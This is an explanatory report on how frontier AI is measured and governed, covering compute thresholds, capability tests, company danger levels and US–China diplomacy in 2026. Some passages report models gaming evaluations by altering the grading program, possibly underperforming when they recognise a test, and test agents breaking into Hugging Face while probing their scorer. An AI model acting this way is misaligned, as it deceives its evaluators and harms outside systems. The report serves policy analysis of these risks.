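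### Ways to stay below the threshold

A developer can also obtain a capable model without a large training run of its own. One way is distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the small model kept 97% of the large one's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Another way is to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute, so almost all fine-tuning is exempt.

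Users can get better results from a finished model by giving it more computing time. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts, although this helps only if someone can tell which answer is right.

The use of computing power to run AI systems after training is growing quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing rules and found that none imposes a duty based on the computing power a developer or user uses after training. Barnett replies that a dangerous amount of run-time computing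 might still need a large data centre, which governments could already be monitoring.

Revising the threshold can't answer the objection that compute doesn't measure harm. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that translates novels, and a much smaller model trained on virus genomes could be more dangerous. The researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that writing fixed thresholds into law is shortsighted. Supporters mostly accept that compute is a rough guide, but defend it as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination, much as the schedules in the chemical weapons treaty determine which plants inspectors visit. This is a good defence of the EU and California laws, but a weaker defence of a treaty that would ban all training above a threshold.

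### A growth target modelled on 2°C

Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed a counterpart to the 2°C climate limit. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so growth of 0.2 OOMs a year means multiplying by 10^0.2, or about 1.58. The target would limit the growth of the largest training runs to this rate until 2050. Starting from 10^24 FLOP in 2022, the limit for a given year is:

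limit = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)) FLOP

The limit for 2026 is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model. Nardo estimated that training compute was then growing by 0.5 OOMs a year, or about threefold. At the fivefold annual growth given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute that started at 10^24 FLOP in 2022 would have reached 6.3 × 10^26 by 2026, a hundred times the limit. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, but under the proposed limits nobody could have trained a model with its estimated compute until 2029.

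Nardo borrows the idea that a clear number can unite people who disagree about policies and reasons, and so deliberately offers no justification for 0.2. Nardo also fixes the starting date in the past, because starting on the day of the negotiations would reward anyone who delayed them. The dispute over Russia's base year under Kyoto shows why the choice of starting date matters.

The comparison with 2°C fails in several ways. A limit on the growth of training runs applies to what developers do rather than to the state of the world. Scientists can estimate the damage at each level of warming, but nobody has worked out which harms a limit on training runs would prevent. Climate change also depends on total emissions, so a small cut anywhere helps, whereas one very capable AI model could do serious damage even if every other developer had stopped.

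Nardo's suggested measure creates another difficulty, because governments would need to agree on an efficiency estimate that researchers cannot narrow to within a factor of ten. The measure multiplies a model's compute by any major gain in efficiency, so that developers cannot escape the limit through better methods. If efficiency triples every year, the compute that a developer may actually use has to fall by almost half each year to keep the adjusted figure growing by 58%. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, compute has to fall by 84%.

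### Permits modelled on carbon trading

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), written for the World Economic Forum, Christoph proposed adapting emissions trading to frontier AI. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs in a given period, and developers would need tradable permits for their share. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and set a multiplier that raised or lowered the number of permits it needed.

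Suppose permits cost $1 million for each 10^24 FLOP, and two developers each plan a run of 10^26. The one with strong safeguards has a multiplier of 0.5 and pays $50 million. The other has a multiplier of 2 and pays $200 million. Better safeguards are worth up to $150 million to the second developer, which would otherwise have little financial reason to invest in them. Christoph would spend the auction revenue on testing and AI infrastructure in poorer countries.

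Carbon trading works because a tonne of CO2 causes the same warming whoever emits it, whereas the danger from compute depends on how much of it goes into a single model. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each use as much compute as one trained with 10^26, but the single large model is likely to be more capable. A company could buy its rivals' permits and train a larger model than any company could without trading, while total compute stayed under the cap. Trading would then concentrate the danger, although a separate limit on each training run could prevent this.

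Setting the multiplier would also require evaluators to judge a model's capabilities, even though Christoph recommends compute because such judgements are subjective. Developers would have a large financial reason to influence the result, just as the refrigerant factories had a reason to produce more waste gas when they could sell credits for burning it. Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm and that companies might split their training runs to stay below the threshold, but argues that imperfect pricing is better than none.

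### Measuring how long a task a model can do

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures capability instead of compute. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon may itself finish such a task in five minutes or take much longer than an hour.

METR's researchers start with a set of tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. They then run an AI agent on each task several times and record its successes and failures. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fit a falling curve to the results:

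chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The researchers choose the values of h and k that best match the record. If h is 60 minutes and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a 4-hour one. The horizon is therefore much shorter if the model needs to be reliable.

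The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, known as their time horizon, has doubled every four to seven months. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the slower rate and 64 hours at the faster one. People without technical training can understand these numbers more easily than 10^25 FLOP, so the time horizon is useful for informing the public. But the tasks are tidier than most work, and results on them give little evidence about fields such as biology. The time horizon also does not measure harm, because the same skill can be used to repair a program or attack it.

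The measure is already running short of tasks that are hard enough for the most capable models. METR said in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its chance of success drops to half, and a handful of results can change the estimate substantially.

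Cheating makes this worse. Some models exploit flaws in a test, for example by altering the program that marks the answers. In 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such runs, and METR did not consider the figures robust. Counting cheated runs as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes. Someone interested in useful work would count them as failures, but someone who fears what the model might do to reach a goal may find the cheating the most important result. The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest, whereas using the wrong rock constants for Semipalatinsk inflated the estimate of a bomb's yield about threefold.

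### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI model may behave differently during a test, whereas measuring a CO2 molecule does not change how much heat it traps. Researchers call a model's ability to detect that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The UN panel warns that this ability could lead models to score lower on tests of dangerous capabilities, whether or not a person has instructed them to.

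Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced the car's pollution until the test was over, which American regulators exposed in 2015. The engineers had to write that software, and investigators could find it, whereas an AI model may learn during training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it. A government could also train a model to do badly on an inspector's tests and deny it, and the inspector might not be able to tell.

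Researchers are trying to look inside models for signs of deception. They can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or train a second program to detect patterns in the model's internal calculations. The written reasoning may not match what produced the answer, and studying the internal calculations requires access to the model that companies rarely give outsiders.

The UN panel concludes that capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. One reason is that tests become less useful as models improve. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% by spring 2026, leaving little room to distinguish leading models. Models may also have been trained on published test questions and answers. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the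 results that the companies choose to share.

### Company danger levels

The largest developers have set their own danger thresholds. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI rated a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. Anthropic originally used AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels for biology laboratories, to link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it required. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" separately for fields such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI's "High" rating therefore has no exact equivalent at the other two companies.

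The definitions of harm differ too. OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's. The law requires large developers to publish their thresholds but lets them set their own.

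Companies also decide how much evidence they need. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI applied stricter safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, though neither company had shown that they would. This caution is sensible, but it means that a rating reflects the company's uncertainty as well as the model's abilities. The UN panel notes that no outside body verifies these thresholds and that there is no standard way to test models against them.

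Some companies now report how much of their own research AI carries out. Automated research could speed up the efficiency gains that undermine compute thresholds. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figures were based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic reported a share of its work and OpenAI reported a type of task, so readers can't use these statements to compare how much each company has automated.

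### Common thresholds, red lines and standards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments recognised their role in identifying the thresholds at which AI risks would become severe without safeguards. *AI risk thresholds*, a proposal by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, urged them to begin with interim descriptions of dangerous models, such as those that can help make biological agents, copy themselves or improve their own code. Experts would later turn these descriptions into numbers where possible. The proposal points out that regulators of radiation and food safety also relied on expert judgement when they had little experimental data.

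Others want prohibitions. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples included bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems copying themselves without human approval. Zero is an obvious limit to agree on, as it was for mirror life, but a ban on a capability still requires a test for whether a model has it.

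The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because it may answer questions about viruses correctly without being able to guide a beginner through laboratory work. He suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a trial comparing beginners with and without the model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe both positions, but report a serious difficulty for either approach, which is that researchers do not yet know how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive.

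Government testing institutes have begun developing common methods. They formed an international network in November 2024 and ran a joint test on Meta's largest Llama model. Small differences in method affected the scores. A further exercise in 2025 tested AI agents in several languages. In December 2025 the institutes renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. These exercises are useful groundwork for consistent measurement, but they have not produced a binding limit.

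Formal standards have so far dealt mainly with how companies work. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, so two companies could both meet it and still build models with very different capabilities. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, but the UN panel found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions.

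### What a rival could check

| Measure | Best use | What a rival state would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Deciding which developers have legal duties | The number of chips and proof of what they were running |
| Number and location of chips | Limiting how large a training run is possible | Sales records and access to data centres, including military ones |
| Time horizon | Showing the public and governments how fast AI is advancing | Access to the model and agreement on how to score cheating |
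| Company danger level | Deciding when a company should add safeguards or stop | Access to the model and the company's confidential tests |

Chips are the best starting point for a metric that rival governments could share. Barnett describes a regime in which governments would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. Inspectors would then have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one, since the same chips can do both. If they could not do this reliably, a government might have to switch off its chips while inspectors watched, and would then also lose the benefits of using existing models.

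A government would also have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips. Smuggled chips may leave no sales records, and armed forces may refuse to let foreigners into their data centres. A state that had complied in full could therefore be unable to prove it. Developers may also learn to train one model across many sites, each too small to be monitored.

Checking becomes much harder once someone has trained a dangerous model. The parameters of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. A government could delete its copy in front of inspectors, but it could not prove that it had no others. A finished model is more like a sample of anthrax bacteria than a stock of plutonium, because anyone who keeps one copy can make more. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent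 the training of such models rather than try to contain them afterwards. MIRI has long argued for halting frontier development, but a government that disagreed would find it just as hard to prove deletion.

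## Artificial intelligence: expert assessments, public concern and diplomacy

Two international expert groups assess the evidence on AI for governments, much as the IPCC does for climate change. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and the other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Neither has an agreed measure of danger to work with, and the United States, which leads the world in AI, has withheld support from both.

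### Two expert assessments

The British government commissioned the Safety Report in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the work. His team published an interim version six months later, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 and appointed the members in February 2026. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

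| | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of all non-military AI |
| Experts | Independent researchers led by Bengio | 40 people, at most two from any country, whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Role of governments | About 30 nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | They appoint the members but do not approve the text |
| Speed | Roughly one report a year, with short updates | One report a year |
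| Disagreement | The writers describe it, and advisers have been able to add dissents | The members record where scientists agree and differ |

Governments therefore do not approve either summary line by line, as they do at the IPCC. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) had recommended closer government involvement at the UN. It proposed two reports, a broad one that governments would help to write and a faster one by independent scientists on the risks of advanced AI. It warned that a UN report by scientists alone could include too little about those risks and still lack political weight. The UN nevertheless chose independent experts and gave them a very broad subject.

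The best argument for that choice is speed. An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. The UN panel cites two rates of growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. At the slower rate, a doubling every seven months, the length grows about 380-fold in five years (2 to the power of 60/7). Governments would be approving text about systems that were no longer in use. But a government that hasn't approved the findings can dismiss them without contradicting itself.

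The UN report is broad partly in response to an earlier complaint. In 2024 Ireland's representative on the Safety Report's advisory panel objected that the report's tone was "excessively negative", and many countries worry more about missing AI's benefits than about its dangers. The UN panel also covers medicine, farming and education. Bengio also serves on the UN panel, so the two groups are not entirely independent.

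### The evidence dilemma

The UN panel's central difficulty is what its members call an "evidence dilemma". *AI explained*, Dickinson's UN News guide to the report, says that policymakers need reliable data before they regulate, but by the time they have enough, the technology may have changed. Bengio's team had used the same phrase in 2025. The problem resembles Collingridge's dilemma about young technologies, except that with AI the evidence also goes out of date. Suppose researchers spend a year showing that a model helps beginners to make a dangerous virus. If the developer has replaced the model by then, it can say that the finding is about an old product, and the researchers have to start again.

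Recognizing the dilemma doesn't settle whether a government should risk acting too early or too late. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) gives an example of each mistake. The United States restricted stem-cell research in 2001 and fell behind other countries, while governments left social media alone for two decades and are still dealing with the harm. Governments can shorten the wait for evidence, however. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the panel recommends continuous monitoring, incident reporting and more testing by outsiders. Requiring companies to report incidents gives regulators early evidence if the danger is large, and burdens companies little if it proves small.

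### Who supports the UN panel

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. *Time* reported the same month that the United States had also declined to back the new Safety Report, after supporting the first edition. Two Americans still sit on the UN panel, because its members do not represent their governments.

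American opposition matters more than the vote suggests, because about three-quarters of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers is in the United States and about 15% is in China, according to panel figures reported by Dickinson. Most of the countries that voted in favour have no frontier developers to regulate. But they have a reason to want the panel's reports, since by the UN's count 118 countries had taken no part in any of the main international initiatives on AI governance. The reports give them information they could not easily produce themselves.

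Fudan University in Shanghai praises the report as a common starting point and credits Chinese developers' contribution to freely downloadable models. It also notes that the members had only a few months to write the report, and that the funding came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American foundation.

The panel prepared its report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. The dialogue is for comparing policies, and delegates had no mandate to negotiate binding rules. Like the panel, the dialogue excludes military AI. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027, when the panel's next report is due.

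### Where experts agree and differ

Bengio's team and the UN panel agree that AI's abilities are growing quickly but unevenly, that tests and safeguards are falling behind, and that outsiders know too little about what companies find. They are much less sure how likely people are to lose control of AI, or when that could happen.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected AGI in 2050. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Much of the 18-year gap may come from the definitions, because Metaculus requires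 the system to pass a fixed list of tests, including assembling a model car. The institute also says its median expert seems to be underestimating progress, based on recent test results.

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary even more. The largest survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts in late 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5%, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10% or more. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and the survey is now three years old. These estimates are opinions that nobody can check against past cases.

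### Reasons for doubt

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed sceptical argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly and are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They think this leaves time to apply familiar safeguards, such as limits on what a system may do without permission. They fear that drastic measures against a speculative danger would concentrate AI in a few hands and make society less resilient.

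The OpenAI incident of July 2026 partly answers the argument that slow adoption limits the harm from AI. AI agents that the company was testing, and had not released to the public, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers no protection against a system that causes harm during its developer's own tests. A sceptic can answer that this was a failure to isolate software, that staff contained it, and that better security would have prevented it. The incident shows that capable agents can act far outside their instructions, but it is much weaker evidence on whether people could permanently lose control of them.

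Others doubt that an IPCC is the right model even if the risk is serious. Governments could water down the findings, and the most important data belong to companies that have little reason to publish them. Pouget and colleagues accept both problems and concede that similar bodies have not gained the IPCC's influence. Some also question whether experts should seek consensus in a field with so little of it, since agreed wording may hide the disagreement that ministers most need to hear about. The practice of recording dissent does more to address this problem than the lack of data, because a scientific panel cannot force anyone to hand data over.

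### Worry without priority

In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the opposite.

People elsewhere are often less worried. Across the 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, the median share who were mainly concerned was 34%. The share was 50% in Italy and 16% in South Korea. Pew did not survey China, but a survey later that year by the public relations firm Edelman found that 87% of people there trusted AI, compared with 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Online surveys in China reach mainly city dwellers, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their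 government promotes, so the true gap may be smaller.

In poorer countries, many people have heard little about AI. Pew found that about half of Americans had heard or read a lot about it, compared with only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans. Yet 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI, twice the American share.

These answers show how much people worry about AI when asked about it. When Gallup asked Americans throughout 2025 an open-ended question about the country's most important problem, about 1% or fewer named AI or any other technology. Some who answered "jobs" or "the economy" may have had AI in mind. In another Gallup survey that year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development. A politician who saw both results could conclude that voters would welcome regulation but not punish anyone for failing to pass it.

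### From the breach to the accord

The events of July to November 2026 are a test of whether this worry affects policy.

| Event | What the parties agreed | What outsiders can count |
|---|---|---|
| July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Nothing between governments | Agents, messages and systems affected |
| "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by AI company employees | Nothing binding | Signatures |
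| 12 September: essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | Anthropic, then OpenAI, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company | Evaluators in place |
| 25 September: Trump–Xi summit | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Meetings held, and whether the channel works |
| 29 September: White House accord | Six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Auditors and committees appointed |

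METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Their actions seemed aimed at finding out how the program scoring their test worked. Governments have no common scale for comparing this incident with later ones. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, rate accidents from 0 to 7, so Japanese and French officials can agree on how serious a leak is before they discuss its cause.

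Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also asked companies to coordinate how fast they develop AI, and governments to cooperate. The promises that followed covered only the use of evaluators, the one step a company can take alone. In the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted duties that an outsider could check, but no limit on what they build, so a company could appoint an excellent auditor and still train a dangerous model. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

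There is little sign of public concern in this record. President Trump changed his position the most. In mid-September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and two weeks later he signed the accord. Between those dates, the heads of the leading companies publicly said they wanted to slow the pace. Their statements explain his change better than a shift in public opinion, which no poll has shown. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure before the summit to prominent people in technology and politics. The breach did not start the talks with China either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced plans in May, two months before the breach, for a joint protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except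 AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

Voters may still have influenced the timing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions that Republicans suffered losses in the November midterm elections. The White House could have wanted something to show worried voters before the vote. But even if that was the motive, an accord that requires so little of its signatories would be weak evidence of voter pressure.

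### One dialogue, two names

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit a few days later, the presidents agreed to continue it and to set up the channel for incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use this name for AI. The Chinese announcement, carried in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), used "artificial intelligence" throughout. Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of the new term, which does not mean that Beijing adopted it.

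The two texts otherwise match closely, so the officials evidently knew that they were discussing the same thing. That is enough for a dialogue about "risks and benefits", but it would not be enough for a rule, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers use the word for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. In November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on "artificial superintelligence", VOA reports. Her ban would cover systems that do not exist yet if the term is read as researchers use it, but the White House's usage would extend it to existing AI such as spam filters.

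Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define "incident". An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer the call. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not an attack.

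GCSP relays a possible definition of a reportable incident that includes stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm and serious loss of control. Incidents would have to be reported within about 72 hours. That deadline may suit a company reporting to its regulator, but a government that has just found an intruder in its power grid would want an explanation within minutes.

The channel was not yet working in mid-November. Senior officials were still mostly contacting one another directly, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency, and the channel could help build one even before anyone settles the definition.

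### Testing and slowing down

Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He has since described an understanding that people should stay involved in military decisions, and Trump has spoken of "joint guardrails", but neither has announced a common test. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November. In the Chinese business magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the dialogue should turn to what developers must do before they release a system.

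The United States and China both have some testing to compare. In June Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release, and GCSP reports that the Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires tests for extreme risks. Exchanging written methods would demand far less than the 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The exchange could still help, since small differences in method change the scores, but neither government would learn from it how the other's most advanced models perform.

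No government has agreed to slow development. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States "must stay ahead", and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The same week, his administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in the AFP report carried by The Straits Times.

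Companies have done more than governments to slow AI development, though only for short periods or single products. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and shelved a public release planned for October. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Companies face the same problem as the cod fishers, because one that pauses alone loses ground to the others, and nobody has proposed a measure of the pace of development that rivals could check.

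### Two readings of the climate record

Those who take climate change as a model point out that climate institutions also began with little power. The IPCC spent years on assessments before governments accepted a temperature limit, and small island states could later draw on those assessments in court. Pouget and colleagues regard shared scientific understanding as necessary but not sufficient for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation. On this view, the Geneva dialogue and the incident channel are worth having even if they achieve little at first.

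Chesterman reads the same history as a "stark warning". Governments find it hard to act on climate change even though it is slow and scientists largely agree about it, whereas AI moves fast, experts disagree, and governments are even less willing to coordinate. He adds that major international institutions have usually followed a disaster, as the UN followed the Second World War. The breach at Hugging Face was not a disaster on that scale, and it led to promises rather than institutions. Chesterman's pessimism does not come from hostility to the proposed panel, since he worked for the UN advisory body that proposed it.

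His argument about time is more convincing. World emissions rose for decades while the climate institutions matured, and developers may need only a few years to build the systems that worry people most. Patience is reasonable only if early steps produce something that governments can use quickly, such as a working channel or a common incident report.

Climate change also divided American voters by party, after years of agreement. Concern about AI has not yet split this way. In Pew's 2025 survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, and a Republican senator, Josh Hawley, opened an investigation into OpenAI after the breach. But the parties already differed over whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, with 54% of Republicans saying they did, compared with 36% of Democrats.
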